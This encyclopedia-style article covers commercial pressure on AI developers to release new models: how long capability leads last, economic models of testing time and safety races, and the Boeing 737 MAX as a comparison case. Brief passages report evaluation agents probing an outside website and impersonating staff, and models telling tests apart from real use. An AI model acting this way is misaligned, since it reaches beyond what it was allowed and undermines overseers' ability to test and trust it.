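# Commercial incentives to deploy newly capable AI systems

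## New capabilities, products and how long a lead lasts

Commercial incentives to deploy newly capable AI systems are the financial reasons a company has to release a stronger AI model soon after building it. They are strongest for frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability available. These include OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and a handful of others, mostly in the United States and China. Customers will pay for a model that can write working software or find security holes, but the same skills can do damage. Developers therefore test models for dangerous capabilities and harmful behaviour before release. This testing takes weeks, during which a rival may launch first.

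Commercial pressure alone does not determine whether or how developers release a new system. Between 2022 and 2026 they rushed some launches, offered some models only to chosen organisations, and cancelled at least one planned release. The pressure to launch a given system depends on how much the developer has already spent and how soon a competitor will offer the same thing.

### From training run to revenue

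The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of an AI product into six stages. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, they run that data through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but no particular use. In post-training, they shape the base model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, and alternate this with tests until the model meets their specification. System integration then adds what a user needs, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests. ChatGPT, for example, is the system built around the model GPT-5. Developers then deploy the product, and afterwards monitor and update it. They earn money from it only once it is deployed, usually through monthly subscriptions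 from individuals or metered charges to companies that connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API).

The developer makes nearly all the decisions from pre-training to release. It commits the money at pre-training, before it can reliably predict what the model will be able to do. Its staff judge when post-training has gone far enough, sometimes with help from outside testers, who often have limited access. Another company may decide what the final product is, for example by building a customer-service chatbot on a model it rents. The developer decides whether to release the model, and to whom, under any safety policy it has written for itself. By the end of 2025, only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of such policies into legal duties.

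This order of events affects the incentive to deploy, because by the time a test finds a dangerous capability, the developer has already spent the training budget and can't recover any of it by waiting. The developer can still control when revenue starts and which customers it comes from.

### Four forms of deployment

Deployment means putting a model to use, with or without customers. Forms of deployment differ in who can use the model and how much of that access the developer can later withdraw.

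| Form | Who can use the model | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | The model itself, though not what it has already done outside the company |
| Restricted access | Organisations the developer has chosen, usually because of a dangerous capability | Access, one organisation at a time |
| General release | Any paying customer, or the public | Access and behaviour, at some cost to customers who depend on the model |
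| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the parameters | Nothing |

Internal use is the hardest for outsiders to observe. Bengio and colleagues report that leading companies use more capable systems internally than any they offer the public. This use is also commercially valuable. Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month. (Agents are AI systems that use tools such as a browser or command line to carry out tasks over many steps.) A developer that delays selling a model can still use it to develop its successor, so waiting costs somewhat less than the value of the lost sales.

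Models can also affect outside systems before a company sells them. In October 2026, agents in a third-party safety evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff, according to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's list of its publications. The agents reached no private data, but the people running an evaluation cannot undo such effects by shutting down the agents.

Restricted access gives selected organisations time to prepare before a new capability becomes widely available. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software vulnerabilities on its own, to find and fix bugs before the public release.

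After a general release, the developer still keeps the parameters on its own servers, so in principle it can retrain the model, tighten the filters or shut down the service. But by then customers have built products on the model. Bengio and colleagues note that repairs after deployment disrupt those customers' operations, and that current post-deployment measures have limited effect. A few models now serve healthcare, finance and education, so withdrawing one would affect users in all three sectors. The developer also cannot recall answers the model has already given, including any that a competitor has saved.

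Only the publication of weights is wholly irreversible, because the developer cannot withdraw copies that have already been downloaded. Users can remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody monitors it. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says the risk of misuse from such a release is persistent and irreversible if the model has dangerous capabilities. Researchers found one such capability in October 2026, when they used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to turn security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users into working exploits. They reported in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* that the model did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

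### What a model costs

An AI model has a large fixed cost and a low cost per extra customer. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. If they keep growing at that rate, the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027.

Computing capacity as a whole costs far more than any one training run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with $433 million in 2023. Developers must arrange for much of this capacity, both chips and data centers, before they know how many customers the next model will attract.

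Serving one more customer costs little compared with training the model. A trained model is a very large file of numbers that can be copied for almost nothing, so the only added cost is the computing time the customer's requests use. That cost is higher than for ordinary software, and newer techniques are raising it. "Reasoning" models use more computing power per request because they work through intermediate steps before answering, and an agent may take many steps to complete one task.

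A firm with this cost structure wants volume, since most of the price of each extra sale goes towards costs it has already paid. It also fears a competitor with an equally capable model. Two companies with interchangeable models can each gain by undercutting the other until the price is close to the cost of serving a request, and at that price neither recovers its training bill. A developer can charge more during a capability lead, the time when no rival offers an equally capable model. If it delays a release, it can still use its chips for older models and research, because demand for chips exceeds supply. It loses the difference between what the new model would have earned and what the old one does.

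### How long a lead lasts

The best public measure of leads is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many standard tests into one number, on a scale where GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI includes a model only if it has results on at least four tests, so the index usually omits models that companies keep to themselves.

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, led for roughly a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the end of June 2026, and that the median lead in that period lasted about seven weeks.

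The pace held through the autumn. In mid-September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, according to figures from Alexander Barry and Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee. Two months later, newer versions, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, held the top two places in Epoch AI's ranking. Epoch AI changed its statistical method on 4 November, so scores from before and after that date may not be directly comparable.

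The seven-week median is rougher than it looks. The margins between models are often smaller than the measurement error. In Epoch AI's table of July 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.3 points and Claude Fable 5 has 161.0, while the uncertainty range around each is more than ten points wide. The order of past models also changes between editions, which can add or remove a change of leader. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is above OpenAI's slightly older GPT-5.3 Codex in the May table and below it in the July one. The median also counts models rather than companies, and a company's lead over its rivals can outlast that of any single model. When GPT-5.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.4 Pro in April 2026, seven weeks after the older model's release, both models were OpenAI's.

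Customers also buy models for particular tasks, so the overall index may not reflect what they need. In September GPT-6 Astra led the overall index and its mathematics part, but it scored 164 on software engineering to Fable 5.1's 167, so a buyer looking for a coding model had reason to prefer Fable 5.1. Epoch AI also tried six models, including the two at the top of the index in November, on real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it sets for employees. A new leader on the index therefore does not necessarily take the old leader's customers. It is still hard to dispute that leads have become shorter, since a fall from a year to a couple of months is far larger than these corrections.

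Open-weight models also limit how long a lead lasts, because they let anyone with enough hardware offer the same capability without paying for its development. In October 2025, Epoch AI put their average lag behind the best closed models at three months. For the first months of 2026 it found a lag of four months, or 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies by field, and on 16 October 2026 Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. AISI had earlier estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The gap is roughly how long a developer can charge a premium. AISI also regards it as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar tools without the safeguards.

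Leads are short partly because of how developers now improve their models. Gains since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computing power for each answer, and a company can do both without repeating pre-training, the most expensive stage. Leads are also shortened by distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's reported spending of about $10,000 on fine-tuning, excluding pre-training. Distillation cannot advance the frontier, since it needs a better model to copy, but it works even on closed models because any customer can collect their outputs. A general release therefore begins to bring in revenue but also gives competitors outputs they can use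 to catch up, so a developer has at least one commercial reason to hold a model back.

Ten leading Chinese AI companies launched 16 models in September 2026, according to a Nikkei tabulation that NDTV cites. NDTV's own count for the same month is at least 10 to 12 "models, variants, and specialized reasoning sub-tiers" that the large American developers launched or updated. Together that is nearly one a day, though the American count is looser and includes items that customers would not call new models.

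The shorter a developer's lead, the larger the share of it that extra testing uses up. Suppose a developer could launch today and a rival will release an equal model in seven weeks, whatever the developer does. Four more weeks of tests would use up more than half of that lead, but about 8 per cent of a one-year lead. Economists have built formal models of such races in which the rival also chooses when to launch. How much revenue depends on the newest model is an empirical question, and Anthropic's share prospectus is one of the few sources on it.

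### Costs that fall on other people

The calculation so far includes only the developer's own gains and losses. It leaves out external costs, which are harms to people other than the firm and its customers. Suppose a company sells subscriptions to an image generator, and a subscriber uses it to make a fake nude picture of a woman he knows. She suffers distress and damage to her reputation, though she was not a customer and did not consent. If two more weeks of work on the filters would have prevented the picture, the company's accounts would include the cost of that work but not the harm it would have spared her.

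Bengio and colleagues also use non-consensual intimate imagery as their example, and call the result a typical market failure because the cost of developing the product does not include the harm it does to society. They argue that the incentive to prevent harm is weakest where the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. Lawsuits could in principle make the company pay for some of this harm. But the developer, application builder and user share responsibility, much of the information a court would need is not public, and it is still unsettled whether existing liability law is adequate for these cases.

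They argue that competition makes this worse, because a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. They do not estimate how much share a company loses by delaying, or how often companies have shortened tests for fear of losing it. Their expectation about incentives is well founded, but the size of the effect has to be measured from actual launches.

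There is little evidence on whether developers' voluntary measures offset the commercial pressure to deploy. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, setting out what they will do as their models become more capable. The frameworks differ in the risks they cover, where they set their thresholds, and what happens when a model crosses one. Several leading developers have adopted common safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence on how well these work over the long term. With little incident reporting or monitoring, outsiders can hardly tell how consistently companies apply the measures, let alone how much risk the measures remove.

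Results from pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and models now more often distinguish a test from real deployment. A developer that tests for an extra month is therefore fairly certain to lose sales but may not learn much, which encourages even managers who take the risks seriously to launch. Testing has nonetheless changed products. In 2025 several developers could not rule out, after pre-release tests, that new models might help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards.

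## Economic models of when a firm releases

Once a model is ready to sell, each extra month of testing lowers the chance that it will do serious harm but costs the developer a month of sales. A firm that cares only about profit stops testing when another month would cost it more than it saves. It stops sooner if other people would bear most of the harm, or if a rival is about to launch.

### A formula for testing time

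Suppose a model released without tests would cause a serious accident with probability p₀. Tests remove a constant proportion of the remaining risk each month, at rate k, so after t months the probability is p₀·e^(−kt). The accident does D dollars of damage. The firm bears a share s of it through lawsuits, fines and lost customers, and other people bear the rest. Each month of delay costs the firm c in lost profit. Its total expected cost is

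c·t + s·D·p₀·e^(−kt)

The first term rises by c every month. The second falls, quickly at first and then more slowly, because each month of tests works on a smaller remaining risk. After t months it is falling by k·s·D·p₀·e^(−kt) dollars a month. The firm stops when this saving has dropped to c. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives

t* = (1/k)·ln(s·D·p₀·k / c)

If s·D·p₀·k is smaller than c, the logarithm is negative. Even the first day of testing then costs more than it saves, so the firm releases immediately and t* is zero.

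As an example with invented numbers, let p₀ be 0.2, k 0.5 per month, D $20 billion and c $0.5 billion a month. At the start, testing reduces expected damage by $2 billion a month. A firm that bears all the damage keeps testing until that rate falls to $0.5 billion a month, which takes about 2.8 months. A firm that bears 30 per cent of the damage saves only $0.6 billion a month at the start, so it stops after about 11 days. Now suppose the cost of delay doubles to $1 billion a month because a rival is close to launching an equal model.

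| Share of the harm the firm bears | Delay costs $0.5bn a month | Delay costs $1bn a month |
|---|---|---|
| All | Tests 2.8 months, 5% risk remains | Tests 1.4 months, 10% risk remains |
| 30% | Tests 0.4 months, 17% risk remains | Does not test, 20% risk remains |

The firm's share of the harm and its cost of delay enter the formula only as a ratio, s/c, so doubling the cost of delay has the same effect as halving the share of harm. With these numbers, each such doubling or halving shortens testing by 1.4 months, until no testing time is left. A law that made the firm pay for more of the damage could in principle cancel out the pressure from a rival.

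Better tests always lower the remaining risk, but they don't always shorten the wait before release. If k doubles to 1, the firm that bears all the harm tests for 2.1 months instead of 2.8 and leaves half as much risk as before. The firm that bears 30 per cent of the harm tests for longer than before, about 0.9 months, because more testing is now worth the delay.

The formula assumes that the firm knows p₀, but a developer mostly has to learn how dangerous a system is from the tests themselves. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this by estimating a system's danger from the most dangerous ability that the tests detect. The model assumes no false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. When tests are sparse or insensitive, the estimate falls further below the truth, and developers take longer to notice that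 a system has crossed a danger threshold. Bova and colleagues name competition between developers as one cause of such gaps, because it can stop the industry from building up good tests or acting on their results. Competition may therefore shorten testing in two ways, by raising c and by making p₀ look smaller than it is.

The formula also treats c as a fixed number, although it depends on what rivals do, and rivals face the same choice.

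### Races between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the mutual dependence of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's system works equals the winner's safety level; if the system doesn't work, it causes a disaster. An "enmity" parameter measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team does not care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

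In the model's Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing only its own choice. If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(e·n), or full safety if that figure exceeds 1. Here µ reflects how much skill matters relative to corner-cutting, e is enmity, and n is the number of teams. More teams therefore mean less safety, since each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by making its own victory riskier. A lower µ also reduces safety, which approaches zero as µ does.

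More knowledge can also raise the danger. The disaster probabilities below come from the paper's formulas, with µ set to 2 and enmity at its highest.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions just enough to stay ahead. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but when skill matters a great deal, adding teams that know only their own capability lowers it, because a weak team then rarely wins. When enmity between teams is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

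Unlike this race, commercial AI has so far had no finish line. The lead keeps changing hands, so coming second in one round does not put a developer out of business. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while all three were at OpenAI, allow for a perpetual race in which companies try to stay ahead but none ever wins outright. They also concede that being first may not be worth much. A later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and there is evidence from other industries that late entrants often do better. If that holds in AI, c is small and developers have less reason to hurry.

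The authors expect a race to the bottom when being first is worth at least a moderate amount. One company cuts its safety work to gain time, which lowers its rivals' expected places in the race, and they cut theirs to catch up. The companies finish in about the same order as before, but with riskier products. This is a collective action problem because every company would prefer that all of them kept up their safety work, but each expects to gain by cutting its own. The authors assume that companies care only about profit, which they call a worst case and do not believe is realistic, since the people who run and staff them care about other things too.

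Drug makers also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that companies in older industries have had to pay for more of the harm their products do. Regulation, liability law, self-regulation and customers' choices together raise the minimum level of safety to one the public accepts. In the formula, liability raises s. A regulator that keeps a medicine off the market until trials are complete has a stronger effect, because it sets a minimum for t whatever s and c are. That minimum applies to every competitor, so waiting for approval does not by itself put one company behind another.

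They did not test this explanation against data, and they mention that racing for a lead may be a poor strategy in some industries. But they give reasons to expect weaker incentives for safety in AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, so they cannot refuse to pay for a dangerous one, and developers and regulators also have trouble measuring safety. Much of the harm falls on third parties. A company can also pay damages only up to what it owns, so once the damages exceed that amount, it bears a smaller share of the harm as the harm grows. A firm could therefore test properly for ordinary faults but far too little for a catastrophe.

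### What a race might do to the pace of development

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a race of this kind. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI system that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's future profits. One lab wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning it.

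A slower lab takes longer to reach each level of capability, so safety researchers have learned more by the time it gets there. Gan asks how much one more month of delay must lower the hazard, meaning the cumulative risk of catastrophe, before a lab accepts it. An industry that decides as a single body has only its discount rate to set against the risk, since some lab gets the prize whatever the common speed. It accepts a month of delay that lowers the hazard by 0.25 per cent. A lab racing against two others accepts it only for a reduction of 8.3 per cent:

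N·r + κ·(N−1)·π = 0.75% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3%

N is the number of labs and r is the discount rate. The first term is three times the industry's figure because each lab counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, which Gan calls the hazard externality. The second term represents the contest for the prize. In it, π is the prize's share of the industry's final value and κ is how strongly the market rewards a head start. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

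| Situation in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
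| Common rule for three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest and the hazard externality both make labs hurry, and the share due to the contest depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first eliminates 91 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If the hazard externality is removed first, the contest accounts for only 39 per cent of the gap. The average of the two is 65 per cent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the hazard treats every gain from speed, including its better chance of the prize, as three times as large relative to the risk. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest's average share falls to 44 per cent, and the hazard externality accounts for more of the gap than the contest does.

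The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions. Gan takes both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls them illustrative. He also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then calculates how strongly the market must reward a head start for them to choose that share. He therefore assumes how fast labs race, and his model shows that impatience and shared risk alone could not explain that speed, given how dangerous he assumes it to be.

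Gan's model cannot be fitted if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, or if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent. In the second case, discounting and the hazard externality alone push labs past the assumed speed, which leaves no role for the contest between them. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median probabilities of 5 to 10 per cent, which would be too low for his fit. He replies that the probability should be higher if takeoff runs at full speed, which the survey figures do not assume. In his checks, competing labs still move faster than they would under a common rule, but the size of the effect is much less robust than its direction, and the 69-month figure is not reliable enough to plan around.

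The labs in his model also earn nothing from customers during the takeoff, so the model is about the speed of research and has little direct bearing on when to release a given product. The common rule omits what users lose while they wait and the losses a catastrophe would cause outside the industry. Counting those outside losses would be a reason to go slower still.

If one lab slows down alone, the risk falls much less than under a rule for all three. When one lab slows to the speed of the common rule, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. Labs would also slow to the common-rule pace if each published every research finding immediately, because none could then get ahead. Real open releases come with a lag and leave some research private, so some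 of the incentive to race remains.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that sets no limit on speed. He finds that it would not slow the race, because each lab would gain as much from speed as before. The audits could still lower the probability of catastrophe, to about 54 per cent if they led every lab to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power. But the labs would put the rest of their computing power into capability research, which would offset part of the benefit. With the same safety research under a common rule, the probability would be 4 per cent. However, the model does not represent auditing. If a bad audit led a board to postpone a release, the accord would affect speed, and Gan's result would no longer apply.

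### Whether rivals can hold each other back

In Gan's model, each lab chooses its research share once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms change speed at any moment and respond to each other. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, advances at a steady rate slower than the firms' top speed. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can "race" at top speed or "pace" themselves by keeping level with the threshold.

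The result depends on how the risk compares with what a firm gains from speed. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which a rival's capability reduces it, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top speed. In the model, a single "effective hazard" summarises the risk of a race that starts from the threshold.

- Below (1−g)(α−β), the firms race. No equilibrium of the main type they study keeps both pacing forever.
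- Between that value and (1−g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1−g)α, pacing remains an equilibrium and unconditional racing does not.

In the low-risk range, each firm earns more if both race forever than if both pace forever, so the firms have no collective action problem. If the race is still bad for the world, it is because outsiders suffer losses that the firms do not take into account. The middle range fits Askell and colleagues' description better, because both firms would generally be better off pacing but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. In one numerical example, the effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, and a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced too. Whether the firms cooperate then depends on what each expects the other to do.

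Faster safety progress, more patient firms and higher risk all favour pacing. Convincing evidence of danger could therefore slow firms down without a regulator. But convincing evidence that their own profits are safe would speed them up, even if it had no bearing on harm to others.

Firms can keep pace with each other only if each can see what the other is doing, and a rival's unreleased models are hidden. Fudenberg and Koh add a deployment lag, a fixed period during which a firm keeps a new capability private before releasing it. A firm that secretly speeds up during the lag builds a lead before its rival can react, and a longer lag allows a larger lead. Pacing fails at low risk and survives at high risk, whatever the lag. At intermediate risk, as long as risk never grows too large, pacing holds only if the lag is shorter than a certain limit. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could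 benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems.

Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, teams choose a safety level once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to lower it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep observing one another and can speed up when a rival does, which makes speeding up less attractive. The second assumption seems closer to the situation of frontier developers, who release models every few weeks and can respond to one another. However, they mostly observe released models, while leading companies use stronger ones internally. The model with the lag also assumes that a system creates no risk before deployment, which is too optimistic, since agents have already probed outside websites during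 tests.

Taken at face value, this economic model gives a commercial developer a reason other than sales to release early. Rivals can see from its released AI systems how far it has progressed, and this can help maintain a pact between them. An evaluator can provide the same information without exposing the public to the systems.

### Delay also has costs

The argument so far includes harm to outsiders but not what users lose while they wait for a release. Each month of delay hurts users such as a programmer who could have finished a project sooner or a hospital that could have found a security hole, and the developer bears only part of that loss.

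Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, find that developers racing to build AI can be better off as a group if they skip precautions. In their model, when the final prize is large and skipping precautions makes a developer one and a half times as fast, precautions benefit the group only if skipping them carries more than a 33 per cent risk of disaster. Developers who copy whatever strategy has earned the most adopt precautions only when the risk exceeds 78 per cent. Between those two figures, they skip precautions even though the group would be better off taking them. Below 33 per cent, penalising speed does more harm than good. But a disaster in this model wipes out only the reckless developer's own gains. If the model included harm to other people, precautions would become worthwhile at a lower risk.

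The release-time formula shows when a firm tests too little. If C is the cost of a month's delay to everyone, including users, the best testing time for society is (1/k)·ln(D·p₀·k / C). The firm stops sooner than that whenever it bears a larger share of the cost of delay than of the cost of an accident (c/C > s). In the invented example, if users lose another $0.5 billion a month, C is $1 billion. The firm that bears 30 per cent of the harm then tests for 0.4 months, when 1.4 would be best for society. Its choice would be right only if delay cost society about $1.7 billion a month, more than three times what it costs the firm.

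Competition widens this gap, because much of what a firm loses by waiting goes to a rival and is no loss to society. Users lose little when one company delays and another sells a model almost as good, which has been common since 2024. They lose far more if every company waits under a common rule. A developer that delays alone can lose customers, but if all developers delay, their order stays the same. Harm to users is therefore a weak reason for one company to hurry, but a much stronger argument against a long pause for the whole industry. Anthropic's prospectus gives some evidence of what a developer loses by waiting.

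### Learning before release and learning from use

Another objection is that waiting cannot reveal some risks. OpenAI gives this as one reason for "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing gradually stronger models so that it and the public can learn from each before the next arrives. OpenAI also profits from these releases, but that does not make the argument wrong.

*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) models the case where regulators learn about harms only from real use. Slower adoption then also slows learning, which generally favours faster adoption. The argument for faster adoption is stronger if society can reverse the adoption after finding a harm. Economic Policy's summary of the argument, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement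 of workers as effects that are hard to assess without putting AI on the market.

In the formula, tests can then remove only part of p₀. Suppose half of the 20 per cent risk shows up only in use. The firm that bears all the harm would then test for 1.4 months instead of 2.8, because it would find too little in the later months. The remaining risk would be 15 per cent, and tests could never have brought it below 10. The firm would be right to stop testing earlier, but it would also have more reason to limit the damage after release, for example by starting with few users, watching them closely and keeping the ability to withdraw the model. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* accepts that the consequences of AI may be hard to reverse, and recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause in development.

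Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also assume that society learns about the risks over time, but conclude more cautiously that adoption should be gradual, typically slow at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Firms that do not bear all the damage adopt at the wrong pace. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* explains that gradual adoption helps because, if the technology turns out to be riskier than expected, it is easier to change course before many industries depend on it.

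Which of these models applies depends on how society learns about the harm. If knowledge comes with time and testing, slow adoption is better because society can wait for it while few people are exposed. If knowledge comes only through use, society learns nothing by waiting, and Gans is right that the case for delay is much weaker. How much society can safely learn through use then depends on how easily it can undo a release.

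Whether to test before release or learn from use may depend on the capability. A school can change how it uses a chatbot after a bad year, and no laboratory test would have shown how a year of use affects pupils. But tests before release have already raised the concern that AI systems could help with biological weapons, and a single misuse could be irreversible. The case for testing first looks much stronger for this capability, even if the tests are imperfect.

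Learning from use also requires someone to notice the harm, trace it to the model and act on it before the next model is released. Because incidents are so rarely reported and the gaps between models are so short, a developer can release quickly without learning much that would make its next release safer.

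## Earlier cases from aircraft, trading and driverless cars

After an air crash or a trading disaster, official investigators can obtain a company's emails, test results and contracts. AI has had few such investigations, so the most detailed evidence on how commercial pressure affects a release comes from other industries. Most of these cases became famous because something went wrong, so they show how pressure can contribute to an accident but not how often it does.

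### Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus, Boeing's chief rival, launched the A320neo, whose new engines promised up to 15 per cent better fuel efficiency. A month later the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft division told employees that the company would probably design a new small aircraft for the end of the decade rather than put new engines on the 737. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than ten years, warned Boeing's chief executive that it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. By the end of August 2011 Boeing had announced the 737 MAX, a 737 with new engines, and had commitments for 496. An industry analyst put the cost of developing the MAX at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

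This account comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. Boeing could see unusually clearly what a delay would cost, because a large customer had said what it would buy instead.

Boeing also promised airlines that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to the MAX without training in a flight simulator. In December 2011 it agreed to charge Southwest Airlines at least $1 million less per aircraft if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders by January 2017 and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The chief project engineer told committee staff that avoiding simulator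 training was a "design objective". When an engineer proposed a computer-based backup for the airspeed readings in 2013, managers refused, partly because of the cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training.

The new engines were larger than the old ones and sat further forward and higher on the wings, which changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors to measure its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing staff found parts of this problem years before the first crash.

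| Date | What happened at Boeing |
|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within 4 seconds. |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a "new function" might mean more certification work and training. |
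| December 2015 | An employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a more powerful MCAS. Within hours Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. |
| June 2016 | An employee raised concerns about faulty sensor readings after a test flight. Colleagues discounted them. |
| August 2017 | Boeing reported to its supplier that an alert for conflicting sensor readings did not work on most MAX aircraft. It planned to wait until 2020 to fix it. |

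The FAA officials who approved the change to the manual did not know that Boeing had just made MCAS more powerful. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions. The chief project engineer, who approved the redesign, said he had not known that MCAS depended on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken so long to respond.

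The schedule mattered too. Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and the head of the programme said one of its mantras was "the value of a day". In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the retesting of the aircraft's electronics to save money. After the first flight, it gave the chief project engineer restricted stock options for keeping to the schedule. But the FAA took more than five years to certify the MAX after Boeing applied, so Boeing's situation was very different from that of an AI developer cutting a few weeks of tests. The promise about training probably did more damage than the deadline. With an extra year, Boeing would have had time to add a second sensor, but it would still have had a reason to play down MCAS.

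### Why the regulator did not stop it

The FAA could in principle hold every manufacturer to the same standard, as medicines regulators do, but it had delegated much of the certification work to "authorized representatives", Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf. Four of them knew about the 10-second simulator result, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing replied that no rule required it to share the documents that recorded the result. In a company survey in 2016, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure". A safety rule can't prevent a rushed or secretive release if the regulator doesn't see the important test results.

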